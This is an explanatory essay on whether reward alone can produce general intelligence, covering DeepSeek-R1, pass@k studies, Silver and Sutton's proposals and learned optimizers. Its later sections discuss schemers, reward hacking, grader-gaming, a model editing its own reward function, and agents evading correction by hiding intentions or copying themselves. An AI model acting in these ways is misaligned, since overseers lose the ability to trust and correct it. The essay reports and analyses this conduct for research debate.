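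Even a perfect experiment might not divide the credit neatly between image and reward signals. Blocking image gradients lowered DreamerV2's score by 96% and blocking reward gradients lowered it by 4%, but these percentages don't measure how much each signal contributed to the world model. Suppose each signal alone took an agent to 90% success and both together took it to 95%. Removing either would lower success by 5 points, so both would look unimportant. If each alone reached 5% and both together reached 95%, removing either would lower success by 90 points, so each would look responsible for almost everything. In such cases, reporting the results for every combination of signals is more informative than naming one signal as the source.

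Faster learning also doesn't prove that reward alone would never have been enough. UNREAL reached A3C's best score ten times faster than A3C did, but A3C did reach it. Ye and colleagues report that DQN, an early model-free agent with no prediction loss, averaged 220% of human performance, with a median of 96%, after 500 times as much experience as EfficientZero. Those results are close to EfficientZero's, so in these games reward alone could teach an agent to play about as well, but far more slowly.

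A3C learned nothing throughout training on one Labyrinth level, but it might have succeeded with a hundred times as many steps. A plateau that persisted across larger networks, better algorithms and much longer training would be stronger evidence against reward alone, as would a proof that reward signals could not distinguish two situations that the agent had to treat differently.

Speed still matters for the learning claim because that claim is about what agents will learn in practice. If prediction speeds up learning tenfold in every environment, a developer could compensate with more computing power. But if the speedup is tenfold in a maze and a billionfold in a real kitchen, an agent trained on reward alone would not learn to clean the kitchen in any useful amount of time. The comparisons in games and simulated robot tasks do not measure how the speedup grows as environments become richer.

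## Language models, trained first to predict and then by reward

Developers of the strongest AI systems of 2026 first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The resulting systems are far more general than AlphaZero or Dreamer, so both sides of the dispute claim them as evidence. One side thinks that the models' knowledge came from prediction and that reward only shapes how they use it. The other thinks that predicting human text is a shortcut that agents learning from reward will stop needing.

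### Reward without demonstrations

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much reward could improve a pretrained model without demonstrations. Developers usually train a model to imitate good solutions before they start reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from a network with 671 billion parameters that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

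At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program gave a reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed a set of tests. It gave a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Nothing in the reward depended on how the model reasoned. Training then scored each answer against the others in its group:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

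Here r is the answer's reward, and A replaces the return G from the simple learning rule. If we ignore the reward for tags and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

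The method therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, the model began with a success rate of 15.6%. At that rate, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If the success rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be 1.6%. An untrained network that chose at random from 40,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts.

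After 10,400 steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the examination rose to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the developers took its most common answer over several attempts. Newer models score far higher, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still calls the training process of DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero's successor, the standard reference for teaching models to reason with reward.

During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Nobody had rewarded any of this directly, so it looks like the kind of by-product the 2021 paper predicted. But the developers did help by doubling the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps, and both scores and answer lengths jumped at that point.

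*DeepSeek-R1* describes its method as "pure reinforcement learning", but that phrase covers only the second stage of training, after pretraining. According to an appendix, the pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code that the model had already seen a lot of worked reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The appendix states that this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

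Another of DeepSeek's results suggests how much the network had learned in pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for DeepSeek-R1 the company first trained the pretrained network to imitate a few thousand worked solutions. That version scored 59.0% on the same examination before any reinforcement learning. A few thousand examples are far too few to teach a network mathematics, so they must mostly have taught it to use what it had already learned.

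### Does reward create abilities or select them?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training with reward gives a model abilities that its pretrained version, the base model, lacks. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that has only become more reliable will beat the base model at k = 1 but not at large k.

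An invented example with two problems shows how the two can come apart:

| | Problem A, success per attempt | Problem B, success per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After training on reward | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made this model much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the model can no longer solve problem B.

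Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The models trained on reward did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256 attempts.

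Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23. The coding results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program must pass every test.

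They also checked whether the trained models fell behind only because their answers had become less varied. Making the answers as varied as the base model's helped slightly, but the trained models still did worse at large k. In another test, the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have produced them. That test covered only two problems, so it adds little to the other results.

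The strongest contrast was with distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can add new patterns of reasoning, unlike the reward training they studied. However, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned partly from reward, so some of the patterns the student gained may have come from the teacher's reinforcement learning.

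Pass@k is also a debatable measure of what a model can do. In the maze, an agent that moves at random and reaches the exit once in 1,000 episodes has a more than 99% chance of reaching it at least once in 5,000. By this measure it can already solve the maze, although it knows nothing about keys. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random text would eventually solve any problem, but reply that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts. This is a good reply on the question of where the knowledge came from. No random process would write a valid proof in 1,024 attempts, so pretraining must have supplied most of what the proof required.

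But a model can gain new abilities by becoming more reliable at old ones. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the base model gets each one right half of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will solve the long problem 13% of the time. Someone could fairly say that this training selected existing abilities, because the base model could already do each step, or that it created a new one, because the base model would practically never have solved the whole problem.

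### Longer training and unfamiliar puzzles

Researchers who disagree with Yue and colleagues have mostly tried longer training or more unusual tasks. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which produced many of the models Yue and colleagues tested, had concluded that training on reward truly improved models and was "not merely reranking" existing answers, because it had raised pass@k by 10 to 30 points. The two projects therefore disagree about what happens when a model is allowed many attempts.

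*Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual. To keep training from stalling, the researchers periodically reset the reference model that limits how far training can drift. Scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. The gain on puzzles may have been larger because pretraining had covered them less well, leaving more for reward to teach. But ordinary scores like these could rise without the model becoming able to solve a wider range of problems. Also, the starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

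The best evidence for new abilities comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used families of artificial puzzles designed to require strategies the model had not learned. On one family, a model with 4 billion parameters never found a full solution in 128 attempts per puzzle. A model with a 1% or 2% success rate could fail a single puzzle 128 times, but it would be very unlikely to fail every puzzle in the family that many times. Reinforcement learning in several stages on 742 training puzzles then enabled the model to solve all 100 test puzzles, which it had not trained on.

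This result counts against the claim that reward can only make existing solutions more likely. It does not show that reward can replace pretraining, since the model could already read the instructions and write structured solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reward can take a model beyond what its base model can do, provided that training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks usually ordered from easy to hard.

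*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) partly supports both positions. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, and got right after training on reward. When the base model sampled its answers instead, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%. Much of the apparent improvement from short training came from learning to format answers correctly. But another 2,000 steps of training after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even on a measure that was lenient about format.

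Together, these studies suggest that short training on familiar mathematics mostly selects among solutions the model could already write, and that longer or staged training on unfamiliar tasks can produce solutions it almost never wrote before. All the studies used models far smaller than the strongest systems of 2026. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to "current" methods and suggested that more training and repeated interaction with an environment might change the result.

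### Human data as a shortcut

Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, expect the first stage to matter less and less. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) accepts that human text gave AI a breadth that earlier reinforcement learning never achieved. Agents that mastered Go or StarCraft did not progress from simulations with one clear reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. But the paper argues that training on human data limits what an agent can achieve, because new theorems and inventions are not in the data.

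In Silver and Sutton's example, an agent trained 300 years ago to match expert answers would have reasoned in Newtonian terms, and no amount of further imitation would have led it to quantum mechanics. People developed quantum mechanics by making predictions, running experiments and correcting their theories. Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same over long streams of their own experience. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as exam results for a tutoring agent or carbon dioxide levels for a climate agent, instead of from an expert's opinion of a proposed action.

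They repeat the reward-is-enough hypothesis more cautiously than in 2021, writing that a single reward, if an agent optimised it very effectively, "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence". They also see that such an agent might be hard to direct. Their solution is a network that combines many measurements into one reward according to what the user wants, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. (Byrnes has criticised this as a plan for keeping such agents safe, which the next section discusses.)

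"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites AlphaProof as evidence for the transition from learning from human data to learning from experience. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. The paper also quotes DeepSeek's praise for reinforcement learning. These are good examples of agents improving beyond their initial data, but AlphaProof and DeepSeek's model both started with human data. They support the view that reward can build on imitation, but leave open whether an agent could do without imitation.

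Silver and Sutton also want agents to have a world model and to correct it whenever its predictions fail. An agent could learn such a model with a prediction loss on its own observations. Silver and Sutton therefore object mainly to where a system's data comes from, while LeCun objects to the signal used in reinforcement learning. A system that learned mostly by predicting its own experience might satisfy all three.

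### The case for reward-based pretraining

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) go further and propose using reward from the beginning, a more radical change. They suspect that predicting text leaves a model in a local minimum, a state that small changes cannot improve even though a very different one would be better. A model that sees many lines like "5 + 3 = 8" can reduce its errors by learning that an equals sign follows the second number. It can get quite far with such patterns without learning to add. The text also usually gives results without the reasoning behind them.

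To separate reasoning from memory, Han and colleagues asked six language models to solve easy problems in two obscure programming languages, Brainfuck and Befunge. Brainfuck programs are written with eight single-character commands that act on a long tape of numbers, while Befunge programs run in two dimensions across a grid. The models were given the full rules and worked examples, and averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and about 29% in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reward training, did far better in Brainfuck than the rest. It copied a five-character input correctly 95% of the time, and no other model managed more than 9%. But it sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time.

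OpenAI's o1 was pretrained and then trained by reward, so its success is evidence for that combination. Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of problems across four obscure languages at its highest effort setting, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. The problems came from *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), but unlike Han and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues let the models run their programs and fix mistakes before submitting them.

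The way the models succeeded partly supports Han and colleagues. In Brainfuck and Befunge, the two models often wrote a Python program to generate the code they needed. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character program directly, which failed, and then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Claude's from 64 to 27. The models' ability to adapt therefore depended heavily on Python, which they already knew well. Still, applying old knowledge in an unfamiliar setting is a form of reasoning, and both models were first trained to predict text. The results make it much harder to argue that pretraining on text traps a model in the way Han and colleagues feared.

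Their other main experiment compared ways of learning Go on a small 9-by-9 board. One agent learned from reward alone. Others first learned to predict the moves of 100 top players and then trained on reward, with a penalty for straying from what they had learned. The reward-only agent won 92% of its games against an agent with a strong penalty and 66% against one with a weaker penalty. Han and colleagues accept that the two methods could end up equally good without the penalty and with unlimited training. So the experiment mainly shows that tying an agent to human moves is harmful.

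Developers of language models use similar penalties for drift from the starting model, because without one a model can learn to write gibberish that happens to earn reward. DeepSeek, however, used a small penalty and every 400 steps replaced the model from which it measured drift, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero could move steadily away from its starting point. Learning from scratch is also easier in Go, because one player wins even when both play at random, whereas a network that writes random tokens almost never solves a mathematics problem.

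Han and colleagues recognise this obstacle and say that training on reward from scratch is infeasible for natural language. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use a very small vocabulary, where random attempts sometimes succeed, then gradually expanding the vocabulary and finally moving to natural language. They would also store facts in an external memory so that the network would mainly learn to reason. They acknowledge that skills learned on the artificial tasks might not transfer to language, and that collecting experience during training takes far more resources than reading existing text.

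### What the new companies have shown

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue learning from experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is based in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that the company was worth $5 billion and hoped to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind had used for games. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) called the company "anti-LLM" and said it planned to build reinforcement learning "superlearners". The company has investors, experienced staff and a supply of computing power, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published results from a trained system.

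Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) had earlier reported that he was leaving Keen, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack. Oak Lab aims to build an agent that learns continuously in real time and runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a dim light bulb. In *A Conversation with Sutton, the Father of Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, 2026), an interview from that month, Sutton said he was still raising money. He was also somewhat disappointed that the field had spent eight years concentrating on human data after AlphaZero had shown what agents could learn for themselves.

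Sutton's design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill, such as walking to the door, that the agent can use as a single step in a plan. The agent invents its own subproblems by trying to control features of its situation. It learns an option to solve each one and a model of what each option leads to. In the maze, an OaK agent might notice that it can change whether it holds the key, learn to fetch it, and then plan with "fetch the key" and "open the door" instead of individual moves. Sutton said in a talk that the agent should learn only from its actions, observations and rewards, and admitted that nobody could build the full design yet (Hu, 2026, *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton*). Like Ineffable Intelligence, Oak Lab does not appear to have published results from a trained agent.

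Even if Oak Lab succeeds, its success might not show that reward is enough as the only training signal. An OaK agent would learn to predict the outcomes of its options, which could involve losses unrelated to the task reward. Sutton also told Jin that he would like agents to measure their own learning progress and treat it as an internal reward. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports Sutton's estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, which suggests he thinks they are missing a lot but have achieved something real.

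### Which reading of "enough" the models support

Language models fit the final-criterion reading, in which reward measures success and other losses may help the agent achieve it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers, and it became better at checking its work and exploring alternatives because these habits led to correct answers. But this is weak support, because almost any AI system fits that reading. The amounts of training data also favour LeCun's account of where the knowledge came from, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from the results of about 5.3 million answers, or at most around ten million bits, after pretraining on trillions of tokens.

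Researchers cannot use the same models to test the sole-signal reading, on which only reward trains the agent. They would need to compare them with a similarly broad system that had learned from reward alone, and nobody appears to have trained one. DeepSeek's exact method would certainly fail on an untrained network, because all 16 answers to every question would be wrong and the weights would never change. But that failure would be weak evidence against the 2021 hypothesis, because a mathematics examination gives a beginner no partial successes to learn from, whereas a squirrel that finds one nut by luck has already earned some reward. The artificial tasks that Han and colleagues propose would be a fairer test. If a network learned to reason on them from reward alone and then needed much less text to learn language, prediction would look more like a shortcut than a necessity.

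## What the dispute means for arguments about learned optimizers

If reward can teach a network to plan, training might also produce a system that plans towards an objective nobody chose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the best-known argument that this could happen in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches for options that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the cap's designer did the searching. Similarly, a network that solves mazes by following learned rules isn't an optimizer, however well it does.

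Their argument has four main steps:

1. In long and varied tasks, systems that search for good actions do better than systems that follow fixed rules.
2. Training favours systems that score better.
3. Training on such tasks therefore tends to produce systems that search.
4. A system that searches needs an objective for comparing its options, and training can influence that objective only through the system's behaviour.

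The danger comes from the last step. In an example from the paper, every door in the training mazes is red, and an agent earns a reward for reaching a door. An agent that searches for routes to doors earns the same reward as one that searches for routes to red things, so training doesn't favour either. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that searches for red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture.

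### Why training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues support their first step with a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x bits whenever the system acts, and spread the rest across the situations. Each situation then gets

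(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Suppose P is 1,000 and a search procedure that contributes x bits costs x² bits to build. (These numbers are invented.) The best amount of search depends heavily on the number of situations:

| Situations | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with that search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
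| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

Search hardly helps when the model has two situations, but with a hundred, training does best to put everything into search. However, the model assumes that no policy works in more than one situation. In the shuffled maze, a few rules about keys and doors work in most layouts, so a hundred mazes may be more like two or three situations. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that many of the model's assumptions are questionable.

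They also argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that for a long maze, a general route-finding program can be shorter than a list of every turn. Training on a single maze could then produce a system that can solve any maze. *Institutional AI* (2026) accepts both arguments and adds that encoding a policy directly would take exponentially more parameters than searching for one. This is a good argument against lookup tables, but general rules can also be compact, so simplicity does not necessarily favour search over them.

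### How the argument depends on the source of the world model

Whether search is worthwhile depends on the task, so the first step of the argument is the same on both readings of "enough". But a system needs a world model to search usefully, and the two readings differ on where that model can come from.

If the sole-signal reading is true, training on reward alone can produce both a world model and the search that uses it, as it did on a small scale in Sokoban. The selection argument is then strongest. "Scoring better" means earning more reward throughout training, and developers could not prevent a learned planner by leaving out prediction losses. The planner's objective would come from its history of reward, but that objective could be anything that happened to accompany reward, such as redness.

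On the final-criterion reading, a prediction loss may have built the world model. DreamerV2's representation, for example, came mostly from image reconstruction. While a network is learning to predict, "scoring better" means predicting more accurately, so training favours search only if search improves the predictions. Finding a world model in a network is therefore no evidence that reward selected an optimizer. Better evidence would be a search process that appeared only after reward training began, and if editing that process changed the system's actions.

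However, a world model learned from prediction doesn't make the selection argument fail, because it could also make search easier for reward to add. In the example with 20 situations, if a ready-made world model reduced the resources needed for a given amount of search to a quarter, the best amount of search would rise from 10 bits to 40.

Training a network only to predict might even produce search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network may need some optimization machinery to predict people, because people often plan, and that it could reuse this machinery for its own outputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likewise says that learned optimizers can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word.

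A language model that learned to plan by predicting human writing would first pick up objectives from the text, and reward would later strengthen some of them and weaken others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) observes that pretraining still seems to influence language models' behaviour substantially after reinforcement learning. Many models probably finish training without learning some cheats that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Anyone predicting such a model's objective from its reward alone would miss the influence of pretraining.

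### Doubts about whether training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why search might not appear even where it would score well. A partial search procedure may be useless, so training by small improvements may get stuck before search becomes useful. Search also takes time, so a limit on computation per action favours rules the network has learned in advance. Memory relaxes this limit by letting a network continue a calculation from one step to the next, as the Sokoban agents did.

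Those agents also show how hard it is to apply the strict definition, which requires an explicit objective. They choose between routes without seeming to calculate each one's reward, so it is debatable whether the best-studied learned planner is an optimizer under that definition. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

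*The behavioral selection model* examines which computations inside a system lead to behaviour that makes training strengthen those same computations, and leaves aside the question of search. It uses "motivations" to describe how a system behaves, without claiming that the network contains anything resembling a goal or a belief. A motivation can be as simple as closing every bracket in a piece of code.

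In this model, three kinds of system could do about equally well in training. "Fitness-seekers" pursue reward, or something close to it, such as their own influence after training. "Schemers" have a different long-term goal and earn reward because it helps them gain the influence to achieve that goal. The third kind has a "kludge" of narrower drives, such as one for passing tests and another for pleasing the model that grades its answers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the kind that emerges, if any, depends on properties other than its performance in training.

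The problem for the selection argument is that training may produce a kludge of narrow drives instead of a system that pursues a single objective. Narrow drives are quick to apply, and a system that has them may not need to search for ways to achieve one objective. *The behavioral selection model* predicts that varied training will count against such drives, because they give no guidance in a new environment. But it also points out that developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward, and one drive for each could then be enough. Varied tasks do not guarantee varied incentives, since a million programming tasks may all reward the same thing.

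This doubt is more about a single objective than about search, since a system with many drives could still plan how to satisfy each of them. Nayebi's recent theorems show that some kinds of task require world models, memory and a degree of modularity, but they don't show that any task requires search.

### Similar abilities, different objectives

The 2021 paper itself gives a reason to worry about the last step. Silver and colleagues write that the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal" to the goal, because many different rewards could produce similar abilities. They don't apply this to safety, but if they are right, a system's competence seems to be weak evidence of which objective it has.

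Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that an agent pursues doors or red things. If 90% of door-seekers and 80% of red-seekers would learn to plan, then discovering that the agent plans raises the probability that it pursues doors only from 50% to about 53%. If the two percentages were equal, the probability would stay at 50%.

The inference has limits, because some abilities are specialised. An agent that can judge the roundness of a pebble to a fraction of a millimetre is more likely to be collecting round pebbles than saving its battery. As earlier examples showed, the discount factor can also determine whether engineering is worth learning. The less robust abilities are to the choice of reward, the more they reveal about an agent's objective.

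A system's behaviour can also reveal its objective when its ability does not. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines training AlphaZero with its rewards reversed, +1 for losing and −1 for winning. It would become superhuman at losing. The two versions would probably share many skills, such as looking ahead, but anyone who watched a game could tell them apart. The door-seeker and the red-seeker, however, would look the same in the training mazes, because both objectives lead to the same moves there. The inference therefore matters most for objectives that diverge only in situations the developers haven't tested.

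What an agent knows may not reveal much about its objective. Nayebi proved that, under certain assumptions, two agents that perform almost perfectly on the same tasks must distinguish the same situations, apart from differences in how they encode them. The theorem is about knowledge, but it suggests that two agents with different objectives could have very similar world models if they trained on the same tasks.

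Developers have one other clue, the reward they used. How much it helps depends on whether a system trained on a reward ends up pursuing it.

### Does training on reward make an agent want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that training an agent on reward generally doesn't make it seek reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Training on reward does not automatically produce such an agent, because reward only changes the network so that some actions become more likely in some situations. Reward could therefore be enough to produce an agent's abilities without making the agent seek reward.

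In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot succeeds, its network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes, and considers pressing it. Turner concludes that it would not, because its existing motives concern rubbish and pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

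An obvious objection is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the robot earns reward only by putting rubbish away, training also selects for putting rubbish away. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people want other things. Turner also rejects the argument from theorems that guarantee certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume exploration so thorough that it would quickly kill a real agent, and an agent that never tries the button won't learn how much reward it gives.

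Turner limits the argument. Turner later noted that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, but thinks the main lessons apply more widely. The essay doesn't analyse training that starts from a pretrained language model. Turner also accepts that an agent could come to want reward if thoughts about reward were already guiding its successful actions, and expects intelligent agents to value reward to some extent, as some people seem to.

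One objection is that even a model-free method can train a network that contains a reward-maximising algorithm. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes an agent that abandons a choice after five failures in a row. Suppose one lever pays out half of the time, the other never does, and the odds are 1 to 20 that the levers have swapped. Each failure doubles the odds of a swap. After four failures they are 16 to 20, so the agent should stay, and after five they are 32 to 20, so it should switch. A network that learned to make this calculation would be working out how to get the most reward, although nothing in the training method refers to levers or probabilities.

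This shows that Turner's conclusion cannot hold for every network trained this way. But a network that had learned to switch after five failures would behave identically, at least until the odds changed. And a network that calculates which lever gives a reward might still not tend to tamper with the machine that records the rewards.

Another objection is that training on varied tasks could teach an agent to seek reward. An agent that learns to solve mazes and write sonnets has little use for its maze-solving drives when it writes, but "do whatever earns reward" applies to both tasks. Turner acknowledges this possibility. *Physics of RL* makes the intuition more precise with toy models, in which it depends on whether what the agent learns about seeking reward in one environment transfers to others. *Demand characteristics* compares the process to psychology experiments in which participants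 guess what the study is about and change their behaviour to match. If a model scores well by guessing what its graders want, training will strengthen the guessing.

*Reward is the optimization target* objects that researchers themselves select for reward, because they keep the methods that earn the most reward. A commenter on the essay accepts that Dreamer's designers worked hard to find an effective method, but doubts that such selection is strong enough to make a network care about reward.

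*2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that language models' frequent cheating does not refute Turner's view, because such cheating almost always means finding an unintended way to score well on a task, which differs from seeking reward for its own sake. Turner also cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

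More recent evidence is less favourable to Turner's prediction. When a grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separated the two by training models on invented documents in which the grader rewarded either honesty or completing the task. One model changed its behaviour to suit the supposed grader far more than an earlier checkpoint had. In another, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33% to 86% after researchers trained it to exploit its rewards. These results suggest that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe earns reward.

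These results don't show why the models behave this way. OpenAI, which also published the study, notes that a model may value a grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Models from several companies now reason explicitly about what graders will approve, but a model scheming to protect another objective would do that too. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* concludes that "we can't tell what it is". Turner is still right that training on reward does not by definition produce a reward-seeker. But the prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward looks less secure for heavily trained language models than it did in 2022.

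### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

In a 2025 reply to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Byrnes agreed with Silver and Sutton that agents trained mainly on their own experience could become superhuman, but argued that the adjustable reward Silver and Sutton proposed would not make such agents safe.

Suppose the system can put different weights on 100 measurements, such as the user's fitness, a company's profits and the number of likes on a post. Byrnes argues that if every weighting would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness might force the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's approval, the agent could coerce the user into giving it. Rewarding only what happens in the next hour would limit such schemes but would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton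 want.

Silver and Sutton's plan depends on people noticing problems and correcting them. Byrnes accepts that this works for today's agents and will continue to work for a while. It stops working when an agent plans well enough to evade correction by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. The claim that every weighting is bad rests on examples, so it doesn't prove that no safe combination exists, but Silver and Sutton have not specified one that avoids the problems in those examples.

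Most of the doubts about learned search don't undermine Byrnes's worry. He expects future agents to use a form of model-based reinforcement learning in which designers deliberately build in the planning, so the agents would have search even if training didn't favour it. The objective, which the agent takes from its learned value function, remains uncertain. In *Reward Function Design*, he uses addictive drugs to show how the value function and the reward can differ. Taking the drug would be rewarding, but many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted, and some addicts take medicine that blocks the drug's effects. An agent might similarly try to change its own reward.

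Byrnes treats the apparent kindness of current language models as some evidence that they are not merely pretending, because they inherit most of their behaviour from human writing. He thinks apparent kindness in an agent trained almost entirely on reward would not be such evidence, since a reward for fitness or profit includes nothing about caring for people. If Silver and Sutton are right that agents can do without human data, developers would also lose human writing as a source of decent behaviour.

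### Designing rewards for acceptable aims

A reward can therefore be enough to make an agent competent without giving it acceptable aims, and the pebble reward might be an example. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

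One of his examples is a penalty for lying, which is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying if the reward depends only on what the grader can detect. Suppose an undetected lie earns an agent 1 point and the grader catches 10% of lies. The penalty has to be more than 9 points before lying loses points on average. If the grader catches 1%, the penalty has to be more than 99 points, and no penalty deters a lie that the agent knows the grader cannot catch.

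Byrnes calls rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world "behaviorist". He argues that they will eventually produce agents that cooperate only while someone might be watching. Human social rewards seem to work differently, because they also depend on what a person is thinking. Someone can enjoy a remark an hour after hearing it, when they realise it was a compliment, or feel proud of an act that nobody saw. Byrnes suggests that designers might build something similar by letting the reward depend on an agent's internal activity. But that could reintroduce wishful thinking, since the agent might earn reward by changing how it represents a situation instead of changing the situation.

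Byrnes also describes a trade-off in how closely training should fit an agent's desires to its reward. If the fit is too close, the agent will exploit every mistake in the reward, for example by kidnapping people's families to get good feedback from them. If training stops early, the agent may keep an objective that only correlated with the reward, such as reaching red things. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution, and he thinks just stopping training at a certain point would be too crude. He still thinks a suitable reward probably exists, because some very capable and ambitious people have good values, and he believes their brains learn from reward.
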